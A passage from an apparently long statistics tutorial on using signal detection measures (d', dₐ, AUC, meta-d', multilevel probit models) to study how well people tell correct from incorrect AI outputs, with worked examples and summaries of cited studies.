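| 5 | 2.77 | 2.56 | 2.06 |
| 10 | 3.38 | 3.29 | 2.79 |
| 20 | 3.96 | 3.92 | 3.45 |
| 50 | 4.67 | 4.65 | 4.22 |

With five outputs of each kind, missing one instead of none lowers the estimated d' by 0.71. People with very different true d' can also get a perfect score. With a neutral criterion, 18% of people with a true d' of 2 would get all ten judgements right, and so would 79% of people with a true d' of 4. Everyone with a perfect score would receive the same estimate, 2.77.

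### How far the corrections distort d'

Hautus simulated experiments with known values of d' and compared the average estimate under each correction with the true value. The log-linear correction was usually less biased and always underestimated d'. The 1/(2N) correction could overestimate or underestimate it.

Both corrections did worst when the simulated person accepted nearly everything. In one setting, the true d' was 1, the person accepted 95% of incorrect outputs, and there were 50 outputs of each kind. The 1/(2N) correction gave an average d' of 0.56, and the log-linear correction gives 0.62 when the average is calculated from the binomial probabilities. With a neutral criterion and the same number of outputs, the average would have been close to 1. A label that made people much more willing to accept outputs could therefore seem to harm their discrimination even if it changed only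 their bias.

Suero, Privado and Botella (2017), in *Methods to estimate the variance of some indices*, use the 1/(2N) correction and repeat Helena Kadlec's objection that Hautus's simulations included unrealistically lax criteria. The objection may be fair for laboratory tasks in general, but it has less force for judgements of AI outputs, because someone who uses a very reliable AI has good reason to accept almost everything.

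Dropping participants with extreme rates instead of altering their data also biases the average, because it removes many of the best performers. *The sampling distribution of d'* (Miller, 1996) calculated the exact distribution of the estimates by listing every possible combination of hits and false alarms with its probability. The table gives the average estimates for people with a neutral criterion who judge eight correct and eight incorrect outputs. The log-linear figures come from applying the same method to that correction.

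| True d' | Average, log-linear | Average, 1/(2N) | Average after dropping extreme rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.10 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 1.88 | 2.04 | 1.69 |
| 3 | 2.57 | 2.64 | 2.06 |

When the true d' is 2 or 3, the 1/(2N) correction comes closer to it than the log-linear one does, but this is partly luck. The z scale stretches high and low rates, which raises the average estimate, while the ceiling lowers it. With eight outputs and a true d' of 2, the two errors nearly cancel. With 32 outputs of each kind and a true d' of 3, the ceiling has less effect and the average estimate is 3.14, slightly too high.

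Estimates from few judgements can also understate a real improvement in discrimination. If training raised d' from 2 to 3, the estimated d' of participants who judged eight outputs of each kind would rise on average by 0.60 with the 1/(2N) correction, 0.69 with the log-linear correction, and only 0.37 if extreme rates were dropped. Testing more people would not fix this, because each added participant's estimated d' has the same low ceiling.

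No correction is best for every design. Chen, Daly and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the distortions introduced when calculating d'*, found that the distortion depends jointly on the correction, the number of trials, the number of participants, how much participants vary and how hard the task is. In the worst cases, it produced false positives or hid real effects. They recommend simulating the planned experiment before running it and offer an online program for this. Zloteanu and Vuorre point out that multilevel models need no corrections, because each person's estimate also uses everyone else's data.

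### The standard error of d'

Even an unbiased estimate varies from sample to sample. With n₁ correct outputs and n₀ incorrect ones, the approximate variance of d' is

Var(d') ≈ H(1 − H) / [n₁ φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) / [n₀ φ(z(F))²]

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. Suero and colleagues trace this formula to a 1967 paper by Gourevitch and Galanter. In each term, p(1 − p)/n is the usual sampling variance of a proportion. Dividing it by φ² converts it to the z scale, where a small change in p moves z by 1/φ times as much. The curve is low near its ends, so extreme rates are much harder to pin down on this scale. A rate of 0.50 contributes 1.57/n to the variance, a rate of 0.90 contributes 2.92/n, and a rate of 0.99 contributes 13.9/n.

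For the checking reviewer, with H = 0.85 and F = 0.30, the two contributions are 2.35/n₁ and 1.74/n₀. If the reviewer judges 100 outputs and half are wrong,

Var(d') ≈ 2.35/50 + 1.74/50 = 0.082

and the standard error, the square root of the variance, is 0.29. If only ten are wrong,

Var(d') ≈ 2.35/90 + 1.74/10 = 0.200

and the standard error is 0.45. The 95% interval around the reviewer's d' of 1.56 runs from about 1.0 to 2.1 in the balanced study, and from about 0.7 to 2.4 in the other.

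The formula becomes unreliable when d' is high and the sample is small. Suero and colleagues simulated a true d' of 3 with a biased criterion and 30 trials of each kind, and found that the formula overestimated the variance by 140% on average. They recommend Miller's exact method, which was much more accurate with the observed rates in place of the unknown true ones.

However, a small variance doesn't always mean an accurate estimate. With eight trials of each kind, a true d' of 4 and the 1/(2N) correction, Miller's exact variance is only 0.056, because most people's estimates are at or near the ceiling of 3.1, far below the true value.

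### How many incorrect outputs to include

In the study with ten wrong outputs, most of the uncertainty in d' comes from F. Adding 900 correct outputs would lower the standard error only from 0.45 to 0.42, while adding 40 wrong ones would lower it to 0.25. The table shows how many judgements the checking reviewer would need to match the precision of the balanced study.

| AI is right | Standard error, 100 judgements | Judgements needed for a standard error of 0.29 | Of which incorrect outputs |
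|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.29 | 100 | 50 |
| 75% | 0.32 | 123 | 31 |
| 90% | 0.45 | 245 | 24 |
| 95% | 0.61 | 456 | 23 |
| 99% | Too few errors to estimate | 2,157 | 22 |

At these rates no study can reach a standard error of 0.29 with fewer than 22 incorrect outputs, however many correct ones it includes. Halving the standard error takes four times as many outputs of each kind. A study of real users of a reliable AI would probably need more judgements than the table shows, because those users accept outputs more readily and their hit rates are closer to 1. With the best criterion for an AI that is right 90% of the time, a person with a d' of 1.5 accepts nearly 99% of correct outputs. Given 90 correct outputs, that person would accept all of them about 30% of the time, and the resulting hit rate of 1 would need a correction.

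A researcher who wants to compare individuals needs many judgements from each. Even with 50 outputs of each kind, the 95% interval for the difference between two people like the checking reviewer extends about 0.8 either way, so most rankings of individuals will partly reflect chance. To estimate a group's average, the researcher can use more people with fewer judgements each, as long as the task is hard enough to keep most of them from scoring near the ceiling. By Miller's calculations, 50 to 100 trials of each kind are probably enough to make the choice of correction unimportant when d' is below 3, but a d' near 5 would require up to 1,000.

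Setting an AI's accuracy at 50% is appealing largely because of this arithmetic. When the experimenter doesn't know H and F in advance, using equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs is a sensible way to get a precise d' from a fixed number of judgements. It also ensures that someone who accepts every output gets a corrected d' of zero. Zloteanu and Vuorre note that lie detection studies typically use equal numbers of lies and truths too.

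The drawback is that participants judge an AI that few people would choose to use. If a question has two possible answers, an AI that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, so ignoring it is sensible. Participants may work this out during the experiment, particularly if they get feedback, and may then stop believing any instructions that describe the AI as accurate. What they learn about when to rely on this AI may not carry over to one that is right 95% of the time, whose mistakes are rarer and perhaps subtler.

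An AI accuracy of about 75% is often a good compromise. The AI is then worth consulting, and for someone like the checking reviewer, the study needs only 23% more judgements than a balanced design, compared with 145% more at 90% accuracy. A researcher with enough participants could also run two studies, one balanced and one with a realistic error rate.

### Participants who saw different numbers of outputs

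The ceiling and the bias both depend on the number of trials, so two people who discriminate equally well can have different expected scores if one judged more outputs. Under the log-linear correction, a perfect score gives a d' of 3.38 with ten outputs of each kind and 4.50 with forty. When discrimination is lower, the person who judged fewer outputs can have the higher expected score. With a true d' of 2 and a neutral criterion, the 1/(2N) correction gives an average estimate of 2.13 with 16 outputs of each kind and 2.02 with 128.

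Miller simulated 5,000 experiments in which everyone had a true d' of 2.56. Half of the 40 participants in each experiment had 20 trials of each kind, and the other half had 80. A standard test at the 5% level should wrongly find higher discrimination in the group with fewer trials in 2.5% of experiments, but it did so in 8.8%.

The same problem can arise between conditions that every participant completes. One experiment in *Joint attention supports working memory when gaze cues are reliable and task-relevant* had more trials with valid cues than with invalid ones. Under the 1/(2N) correction, the largest possible d' was about 3.18 for valid cues and 1.93 for invalid cues, so a participant who made no mistakes would have seemed to do much better with valid cues.

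In studies of AI advice, the number of trials can differ between participants even when everyone sees the same outputs, because some people skip questions or choose "not sure". When a researcher counts only switches after an initial disagreement, the number also depends on how good people are at the task. Suppose each of 100 two-choice questions comes with advice that is right 80% of the time, and that people's errors are unrelated to the AI's. Someone who gets 90% right alone will disagree with about 8 pieces of correct advice and 18 pieces of incorrect advice. For someone who gets 60% right alone, the numbers are about 32 and 12. If both people switch to all of the correct advice and none of the incorrect advice, the more skilled person will still have a lower log-linear d' (3.53, compared with 3.94).

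## Unequal spread, confidence ratings and ROC curves

Collecting more judgements makes an estimate of d' more precise, but it doesn't remove the error caused by using a wrong model. The equal-variance model assumes that the evidence varies as much for incorrect outputs as for correct ones. AI errors may well break this assumption, because incorrect outputs could range from absurd to entirely convincing, while correct ones all look fairly good. For example, one wrong solution might give a car a speed of a million kilometres an hour, while another might have a single wrong sign in its ninth line.

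This is a hypothesis to check, and the opposite is also plausible, because some correct answers are easy to confirm while others look strange. Mistakes in the answer key can also create unequal spread. If a fifth of the outputs listed as incorrect are really correct, then for a reviewer with a d' of 1.56, the standard deviation of the evidence for that list will be about 1.18 instead of 1.

### A change of threshold that looks like better discrimination

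Suppose the evidence for correct outputs has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while the evidence for incorrect outputs has a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. With a threshold t,

z(H) = (1 − t)/1

z(F) = (−0.5 − t)/1.5

| Threshold t | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d' | Percent correct, balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 67% |
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 1.00 | −0.33 | 1.33 | 74% |
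| −1 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 2.00 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 67% |

The person has the same evidence in all three rows, yet d' rises from 1.00 to 1.67 as the threshold falls. Lowering the threshold by one unit raises z(H) by 1 but z(F) by only 0.67, because z(F) comes from the wider curve, where one unit is a smaller fraction of the standard deviation. The threshold therefore no longer cancels when we subtract z(F) from z(H).

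If a flattering label lowered people's threshold from 1 to −1, they would accept four times as many wrong answers, yet d' would rise, wrongly implying that the label had made them better judges. If correct outputs varied more than incorrect ones, d' would fall instead, and a label that only made people readier to accept outputs would seem to harm their discrimination.

Combining the two equations to remove t gives a straight line:

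z(H) = a + s·z(F)

Here s is the standard deviation for incorrect outputs divided by the one for correct outputs, and a is the distance between the means in standard deviations of the correct outputs. (In this example both happen to be 1.5.) Subtracting z(F) from both sides gives

d' = a + (s − 1)·z(F)

When s is 1, the last term disappears and d' doesn't depend on the threshold. Otherwise, moving the threshold changes d' by (s − 1) times the change in z(F), however many outputs people judge.

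One pair of rates can't reveal unequal spread, because the model now has three unknowns (a, s and the threshold) and the data supply only two numbers. Two conditions aren't enough either. A researcher who assumes equal spread will conclude from the top and bottom rows that discrimination improved, while one who assumes that discrimination stayed the same will find that s = 1.5 and only the threshold moved. Both explanations fit all four rates exactly.

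### How often this produces false findings

In *Type I error rates and power analyses for single-point sensitivity measures*, Rotello, Masson and Verde (2008) simulated experiments with two conditions and compared the conditions using d', percent correct and other measures that need only one hit rate and one false alarm rate. The rate of false positives was "often unacceptably high", and was lowest when a measure's assumptions matched the data.

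Levi, Rotello and Goshen-Gottstein, in *Stop using d′ and start using da*, repeated this work with 1,476 combinations of settings and 10,000 simulated experiments for each. Every simulated person had the same evidence in both conditions, and only the thresholds differed. With equal normal curves, d' gave the expected 5% of false positives. With one curve 25% wider than the other, the rate rose with the number of people and trials. It reached 100% with 100 people and 256 trials per condition when the threshold moved by at least half a standard deviation, so every replication of such a study would also find a false difference.

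Real experiments should find a false difference in d' somewhat less often than a comparison that reuses the same evidence in both conditions, because reuse removes most of the noise that would otherwise hide a small difference. Suppose two separate groups judge outputs with the unequal curves above, and a label lowers the threshold from 0.25 to −0.25. The expected d' rises from 1.25 to 1.42. If judgements are independent, a standard test will find a significant difference in about 9% of experiments with 100 judgements of each kind per group, 22% with 400 and 83% with 2,500. Large samples make a null result for d' informative, but they also make this false positive likely.

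### Several points from confidence ratings

The remedy is to measure the hit and false alarm rates at several thresholds. Researchers can shift a person's threshold by changing the base rate or the rewards between blocks of trials, but confidence ratings take less effort. Suppose the person in the example chooses among four responses, separated by thresholds at 1, 0 and −1.

| Response | Per 1,000 correct outputs | Per 1,000 incorrect outputs |
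|---|---|---|
| Surely correct | 500 | 159 |
| Probably correct | 341 | 211 |
| Probably wrong | 136 | 261 |
| Surely wrong | 23 | 369 |

Counting only "surely correct" as acceptance gives H = 0.50 and F = 0.16. Also counting "probably correct" raises them to 0.84 and 0.37, and adding "probably wrong" raises them to 0.98 and 0.63. One set of ratings therefore reproduces all three rows of the earlier table.

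Plotting z(H) against z(F) gives the *z-ROC*. If the evidence is normal, its points lie on a straight line with slope s, apart from sampling error. Here the slope is 1.5, whereas equal spread would give a slope of 1. The slope then goes into a measure called *dₐ* ("d-sub-a"):

dₐ = √[2/(1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s·z(F)]

This is the distance between the two means divided by the root mean square of the two standard deviations. In the example that is 1.5/1.27, or 1.18, and all three points give this value. When s is 1, dₐ equals d'. (Some researchers define s the other way up, in which case it multiplies z(H) instead.)

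Levi, Rotello and Goshen-Gottstein calculate a slope for each person and require at least three distinct points in each condition. In their simulations with normal curves, dₐ gave about 5% false positives whether or not the spreads were equal. In Part II of *Stop using d′ and start using da*, they tested people's memory many times, changing only how readily people said "old", and again only dₐ kept false positives near 5%.

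Many studies of AI advice are too small for this method. Eight judgments from one person are too few to estimate a usable slope, and a person who uses only the ratings "surely correct" and "surely wrong" gives just one point on the ROC curve. A small study would have to estimate one slope for everyone, although slopes in memory experiments vary between people from about 0.5 to above 1.

Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau (2026), in *Correcting for Unequal Variance in Signal Detection Models Using Response Time*, propose using response times instead of confidence ratings, treating a faster response as a more confident one. In 11 datasets where people reported whether they saw a faint target, dₐ averaged 1.36 with response times and 1.43 with confidence ratings. The two versions also ranked people similarly. The method may work less well for AI outputs, because response times would also depend on how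 long each answer is and how fast the person reads.

### What slopes researchers have found

In memory experiments the slope averages about 0.8, so evidence for old items varies more than evidence for new ones. In the visual datasets Miyoshi and colleagues analysed, the evidence varied about 1.5 times as much when a target was present. The average d' was 29% higher than the dₐ from confidence ratings, and d' overstated discrimination most for people with strict criteria. Tasks where people choose between two patterns, such as upward and downward motion, usually come closer to equal spread.

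These figures suggest another explanation for the mammogram results, where d' was 2.04 in ordinary screening and 1.42 when half the images showed cancer. The two pairs of hit and false alarm rates lie on a z-ROC with a slope of about 0.5. If the evidence varied twice as much for images with cancer as for images without, the change in criterion alone would explain the whole drop in d'. If it varied 1.5 times as much, the change in criterion would explain about two thirds of the drop.

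The closest evidence on AI answers goes against the hypothesis that errors vary more. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, asked three small language models factual questions and used the probability each model gave its own answer as the evidence. The z-ROC slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions, which suggests that correct answers varied more. But the fitted curves implied different ratios of spread from the slopes, a sign that the evidence wasn't quite normally distributed. None of these slopes comes from people judging AI answers, and a reader may find an answer convincing even when the model gave it a low probability.

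A slope that differs from 1 in ratings data doesn't prove that the evidence has unequal spread, either. *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data* (Maniscalco and Lau, 2014) simulated people with equal spread whose confidence was more informative after one response than after the other, and the unequal-variance model fitted these data well. A reviewer might know which rejections rest on a definite error but have only a vague sense of which acceptances are safe. Changing the base rate or the rewards would help distinguish unequal spread from uneven confidence, because it moves the threshold for accepting outputs directly.

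### What the area under the curve assumes

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that a correct output gets a higher rating than an incorrect one, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 means no discrimination. A researcher can calculate AUC from the ratings without assuming normal curves or equal spread. Under the normal model, AUC = Φ(dₐ/√2), which is 0.80 in the example.

AUC does depend on how people use the scale. With the four responses above, joining the points with straight lines gives an AUC of 0.78. With only "correct" and "wrong", and a threshold of 0, AUC is 0.74, which equals percent correct on a balanced set. If the same person used the four responses more generously, with thresholds at −1, −2 and −3, AUC would be 0.67, lower than with two responses. The evidence is the same, but most outputs would get the top rating and tie with each other.

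AUC also averages over thresholds that people may never use in practice. Two people's ROC curves can cross when their slopes differ, so the person with the larger area may have the lower hit rate at the false alarm rates that matter.

### What people think language models know

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, used AUC to compare people's confidence in AI answers with the models' confidence. Each of 301 people saw 40 questions with an AI's answers, usually with an explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from school and professional exams, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. All three models are now well out of date.

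The researchers measured each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. For trivia, they used the probability it assigned to the statement that its answer was true. They chose questions across the whole range of confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Participants never saw these probabilities.

The table gives the results for the 122 people who saw the models' ordinary explanations. The dₐ values are converted from AUC on the assumption that the evidence is normally distributed.

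| Answers from | People's AUC | Model's AUC | People's dₐ | Model's dₐ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.602 | 0.746 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.592 | 0.781 | 0.33 | 1.10 |

People did little better than chance, although the models' probabilities held much more information about which answers were right. The explanations evidently did not convey most of it. The size of the gap is less certain, because the AUC formula that Steyvers and colleagues print gives no credit for ties. If they applied it as printed, it would understate people's AUC, since people tend to repeat round numbers, which creates ties.

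The other 179 people saw answers that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Some answers had a long explanation, some a short one and some none. People were more confident in an answer when its wording was surer and when its explanation was longer. But longer explanations did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical test favoured no difference.

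Both these AUCs are lower than those for ordinary explanations, probably because the researchers varied the wording independently of the model's confidence. Answers worded with "I am sure" were therefore no more likely to be right than other answers.

To estimate the effect of wording that matches the model's confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgements where the two happened to match. AUC was then higher than with ordinary explanations for all three models. This is promising, but no participant used an AI whose wording consistently matched its confidence. People who did might learn to rely on the wording more.

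Even with matched wording, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't show which of the other three options is right. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the AI was right 39% of the time.

Steyvers and colleagues also measured calibration, how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. People mostly overestimated the AI on the multiple-choice questions. Calibration is separate from discrimination. Someone who gives 95% confidence to every right answer and 90% to every wrong one has a perfect AUC but is badly overconfident about the wrong answers.

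### Whose confidence, and in what

Studies of people and AI use similar measures for three different abilities.

| Ability | What may be right or wrong | Confidence that matters |
|---|---|---|
| A person's discrimination of AI correctness | The AI's output | The person's confidence in the output |
| A person's insight into their own correctness | The person's own judgement | The person's confidence in that judgement |
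| An AI's ability to signal its own correctness | The AI's output | The AI's confidence in the output |

Participants can easily take the question "How confident are you?" to mean either confidence in the AI's answer or confidence in their own judgement. Someone who is certain that the answer is wrong would report about 0% under the first reading and 100% under the second. If participants differ in which reading they use, neither AUC nor any other measure can recover what they meant.

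The usual measure of insight into one's own correctness is *meta-d'*. Maniscalco and Lau call the judgement the type 1 task and rating one's confidence in it the type 2 task. Meta-d' is the d' that an ideal observer, whose confidence used all the evidence behind the judgement, would need to produce the observed ratings. Because the two measures have the same units, researchers can divide meta-d' by d'. If a reviewer judges AI outputs with a d' of 1.5 and has a meta-d' of 1.0, the ratio is 0.67, so the reviewer's confidence uses less information than the judgements do. A reviewer whose d' and meta-d' are both 0.3 has a ratio of 1 and is poor at spotting AI errors, but has as much insight as such weak evidence allows.

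A plain AUC for people's confidence in their own judgements would miss this distinction, because it tends to rise with d'. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring the metacognition of AI*, make the same argument about AI systems and apply meta-d' to three language models. In one task, the models judged whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence. GPT-5's d' was more than twice as high as that of the other two models, but the differences in the ratio were inconclusive, so GPT-5 was much better at the task without clearly having better insight into its mistakes. Servajean and Servajean acknowledge that the ratio is an imperfect correction, because recent work suggests that it still depends somewhat on d' and on overall confidence.

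An AI can be more useful than a more accurate one if its confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy: How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity improves AI-assisted Decision Making*, derive a formula for how often a person will be right if they follow the AI only when its confidence indicates that it is more likely to be right than they are. For a person who is right 60% of the time alone, an AI with 70% accuracy and an AUC of 0.92 would raise accuracy to 81%, while an AI with 75% accuracy and an AUC of 0.64 would raise it only to about 75%. In an experiment where 110 participants judged which colour of dot was most common, they did better with an AI whose confidence separated its right and wrong answers more clearly.

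This AUC measures how well confidence separates the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. In most machine-learning papers, AUC instead measures how well a system separates two kinds of case, such as scans with and without cancer. A high AUC in that second sense doesn't show that a doctor can tell from the system's confidence when it has made a mistake.

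## Multilevel probit regression and change across trials

People who use an AI for a while may learn to recognise its mistakes, or they may become more trusting. A single d' or AUC can't show these changes because it combines all of a person's judgements. Researchers can test for either change by estimating d' and c with a regression that includes the trial number (the output's place in the sequence) as a predictor.

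### The signal detection model as a regression

A regression for yes-or-no responses predicts the probability of a "yes". Here "yes" means accepting the output, and the only predictor, X, is ½ for a correct output and −½ for an incorrect one. In a *probit regression* the terms add up on the z scale, and Φ converts their sum to a probability:

P(accept) = Φ(b0 + b1·X)

Putting in the two values of X and applying z to both sides gives

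z(H) = b0 + b1/2

z(F) = b0 − b1/2

Subtracting the bottom line from the top one gives b1 = z(H) − z(F), which is d'. Averaging the two lines gives b0 = ½[z(H) + z(F)], which is −c. Zloteanu and Vuorre cite a 1998 paper by DeCarlo for this equivalence. For the checking reviewer, with H = 0.85 and F = 0.30, b1 is 1.56 and b0 is 0.26.

The two models match because they make the same assumptions. A textbook chapter, Stata Press' *Dichotomous or binary responses*, describes probit regression as a model of an unseen continuous response, which is the sum of the predictors' effects and a normally distributed error. The person answers "yes" when this sum exceeds zero. In signal detection terms, the unseen response is the evidence, shifted so that the person's threshold is at zero. Statisticians fix the standard deviation of the error at 1 because doubling it along with all the coefficients would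 leave every probability unchanged. For the same reason, signal detection researchers can choose the unit of d'.

Many researchers instead use logistic regression, which adds up the terms on the log-odds scale. Stata Press notes that the two curves are so similar that telling them apart would take a huge sample, but the coefficients have different units. For the checking reviewer, logistic regression gives a coefficient of 2.58 instead of 1.56, and anyone who reads it as d' will greatly overestimate the reviewer's ability.

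### How the coding of X changes the coefficients

The values ½ and −½ are one possible coding, and software often uses another. The table shows the results for the checking reviewer's judgements under four codings.

| Correct outputs | Incorrect outputs | Intercept | Coefficient of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | −½ | −c = 0.26 | d' = 1.56 |
| 1 | 0 | z(F) = −0.52 | d' = 1.56 |
| 0 | 1 | z(H) = 1.04 | −d' = −1.56 |
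| 1 | −1 | −c = 0.26 | d'/2 = 0.78 |

An online introduction, *Signal Detection Theory: I*, uses the coding with 1 and 0, where the intercept is z(F). Someone who mistakes this intercept for −c will conclude that the reviewer's c is 0.52, a clear reluctance to accept, when it is actually −0.26. It is easy to code correct outputs as 0 by accident, because the statistics language R orders categories alphabetically and gives the first one, here "correct", the value 0.

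The coding matters even more once the regression includes other predictors. Suppose a label on the AI's answers raises the hit rate from 0.69 to 0.84 and leaves the false alarm rate at 0.31. The regression now includes a predictor that is 1 for labelled answers and 0 for the rest, along with its product with X. When X is coded ½ or −½, the label's own coefficient is the change in −c, which is 0.25. When X is coded 1 or 0, it is the change in z(F), which is 0. A researcher who takes that 0 to mean the label had no effect on bias would be wrong if bias is measured by c, which fell by 0.25. The coefficient of the product is the change in d', which is 0.5 under both codings.

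### Why judgements should not be pooled

So far the regression has described one person. With many participants, the simplest approach is to put all their judgements into one regression and ignore who made them. Suppose two people both have a d' of 2, but one is strict and the other lenient, and they judge the same number of outputs.

| | c | H | F | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict person | 1 | 0.500 | 0.023 | 2 |
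| Lenient person | −1 | 0.977 | 0.500 | 2 |
| Both together | 0 | 0.739 | 0.261 | 1.28 |

The pooled d' is 1.28, although neither person discriminates that poorly. Differences between people's thresholds act like extra noise in the evidence, just as shifts in one person's threshold do. If everyone has the same d' and people's criteria follow a normal curve with standard deviation σ, the pooled estimate is

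pooled d' = d' / √(1 + σ²)

The number of people doesn't appear in this formula, so recruiting more of them won't help.

Pooling can also create a spurious difference in d' between conditions. Suppose everyone has a d' of 1.5, and a new interface makes some people more trusting and others more suspicious, so that σ rises from 0.3 to 1. The pooled d' falls from 1.44 to 1.06 because people's thresholds vary more, even though each person discriminates as well as before.

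Calculating a d' for each person and then averaging avoids this problem, but with few judgements per person, many rates will be 0 or 1 and need correcting. *Calculating estimates of sensitivity from group data* (Hautus, 1997) compares pooling with averaging to find when each is less biased. With a multilevel model, researchers don't have to choose between the two.

### Giving each participant and each output its own terms

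A *multilevel model* keeps all the judgements in one regression but gives each participant their own coefficients:

z(P(accept)) = (b0 + u0) + (b1 + u1)·X + w

The terms u0 and u1 are how far this participant's intercept and slope differ from the average, so the participant's d' is b1 + u1 and their c is −(b0 + u0). The term w belongs to the output and is positive if the output looks more convincing to everyone than others of its kind, such as a wrong solution that is neatly laid out. The model assumes that u0, u1 and w each follow a normal curve centred on zero, and the software estimates the width of each curve.

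Because participants' coefficients come from a common curve, everyone's data contribute to the estimate for each person. Statisticians call this *partial pooling*. An estimate that rests on few judgements moves a long way toward the group average, and one that rests on many judgements hardly moves. Suppose the average d' in a group is 1.0 and the standard deviation across people is 0.5. One participant accepts 9 of 10 correct outputs and 3 of 10 incorrect ones, which gives a d' of 1.81 with a standard error of 0.68. The weight on the participant's own result is roughly

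0.5² / (0.5² + 0.68²) = 0.35

so the partially pooled estimate is 1.0 + 0.35 × 0.81, or about 1.28. If the participant had judged 100 outputs of each kind with the same rates, the weight would be 0.84 and the estimate 1.68. Partial pooling is also why these models need no correction for hit rates of 1.

Partial pooling makes individual estimates more accurate on average, but it usually underrates someone who really is exceptional. The estimates are also unsuitable for a later t-test (a standard test for a difference between averages), because each one depends on everyone else's data. It is better to compare groups within the model by adding group membership as a predictor.

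The output terms change the unit of d'. In the equal-variance model, part of the spread in the evidence comes from some outputs looking better than others. A model with output terms removes that part and uses only the remaining spread as its unit. If w has a standard deviation of 0.58, a d' of 1.5 in this model corresponds to a d' of 1.5/√(1 + 0.58²), or 1.30, calculated from a person's hit and false alarm rates. Zloteanu and Vuorre describe the lower figure as an underestimate. One could equally say that the two figures are in different units, and a researcher who compares d' across studies needs to know which unit each study used.

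### Why leaving out the outputs overstates certainty

Suppose a study uses 20 correct and 20 incorrect outputs, and by chance several of the incorrect ones are unusually convincing. Every participant sees the same outputs, so everyone's d' is lower than it would have been with a more typical selection. Testing 1,000 people instead of 100 doesn't correct for this. But a t-test on the participants' d' values accounts only for differences between people, so its result will look more precise than it is.

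Murayama, Sakaki and colleagues studied this problem in research on how well people predict their own memory. In their simulations, tests on scores calculated for each participant produced far too many false positives when items differed from one another. They argue that this happens with any score, including signal detection measures. Multilevel models, also called mixed-effects models, did better.

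The lie detection tutorial by Zloteanu and Vuorre shows how large the effect can be. They generated artificial data with the properties of a real experiment, in which 106 judges each called 40 statements, half of them lies, either "lie" or "truth". The signal is a lie, so a positive c means reluctance to say "lie". Their model, with terms for judges and statements, gave these results:

- d' was 0.004, with a 95% interval from −0.35 to 0.38.
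- c was 0.27, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.47.

The judges therefore leaned toward believing statements, but the results don't show whether they could tell lies from truths. The data are consistent with anything from a moderate ability to detect lies to a moderate tendency to mistake lies for truths and truths for lies.

In a companion notebook, which analyses a slightly different version of the data, Zloteanu and Vuorre also applied the conventional test to the judges' individual d' values. The test gave an interval from −0.085 to 0.10, while the multilevel model gave one about four times as wide, from −0.37 to 0.36. A researcher who relied on the narrower interval would confidently report that people can't detect lies.

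The notebook's estimates suggest that the interval is wide mainly because the statements differ, although the tutorial attributes the width to differences between judges in how well they discriminate. The standard deviation between statements was 0.58. With 20 lies and 20 truths, the selection of statements alone gives d' a standard error of 0.58 × √(1/20 + 1/20), or 0.18, and so an interval of about ±0.36, which is almost the whole width. The judges' d' values had a standard deviation of 0.34, which contributes only 0.34/√106, or 0.03, to the standard error. Doubling the number of judges would hardly narrow the interval, while doubling the number of statements would reduce it to about ±0.27.

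The right interval depends on what the researcher wants to conclude. The narrow one estimates how new judges would do on the same 40 statements, which makes sense if the statements are a fixed exam. The wide one covers both new judges and new statements. Studies of AI outputs almost always aim at the wider conclusion, because they use particular answers, such as the eight on physics, to learn about AI outputs more generally.

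Comparisons between groups suffer less from this problem, provided that all groups judge the same items. In the tutorial's data, some judges had received training based on emotions, some a bogus training and some none. Both kinds of training raised d' with a probability of about 99%, even though the average d' was so uncertain. An unusually convincing lie lowers d' in all three groups, so most of its effect cancels when one group is compared with another. (The data are artificial, so they aren't new evidence that bogus training works.)

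### Adding the trial number

Let t be the number of outputs a person has already judged, so that t = 0 on the first trial. To let both d' and c change over time, the regression needs t itself and its product with X:

P(accept) = Φ(b0 + b1·X + b2·t + b3·X·t)

Setting X to ½ and then to −½ gives

z(H) = b0 + b1/2 + (b2 + b3/2)·t

z(F) = b0 − b1/2 + (b2 − b3/2)·t

Subtracting and averaging as before,

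d' = b1 + b3·t

c = −b0 − b2·t

So b3 is the change in d' per trial, and −b2 is the change in c per trial. On the z scale, the hit rate changes by b2 + b3/2 per trial and the false alarm rate by b2 − b3/2.

Suppose a study finds b0 = 0.3, b1 = 0.6, b2 = −0.005 and b3 = 0.015.

| Outputs already judged | d' | c | z(H) | z(F) | H | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | −0.30 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
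| 30 | 1.05 | −0.15 | 0.68 | −0.38 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| 60 | 1.50 | 0.00 | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0.77 | 0.23 |

These people accept half of all errors at the start and fewer than a quarter by the end, while their hit rate barely changes. They have become stricter and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The two changes add together for incorrect outputs (−0.005 − 0.0075 = −0.0125 per trial) and nearly cancel for correct ones (−0.005 + 0.0075 = 0.0025).

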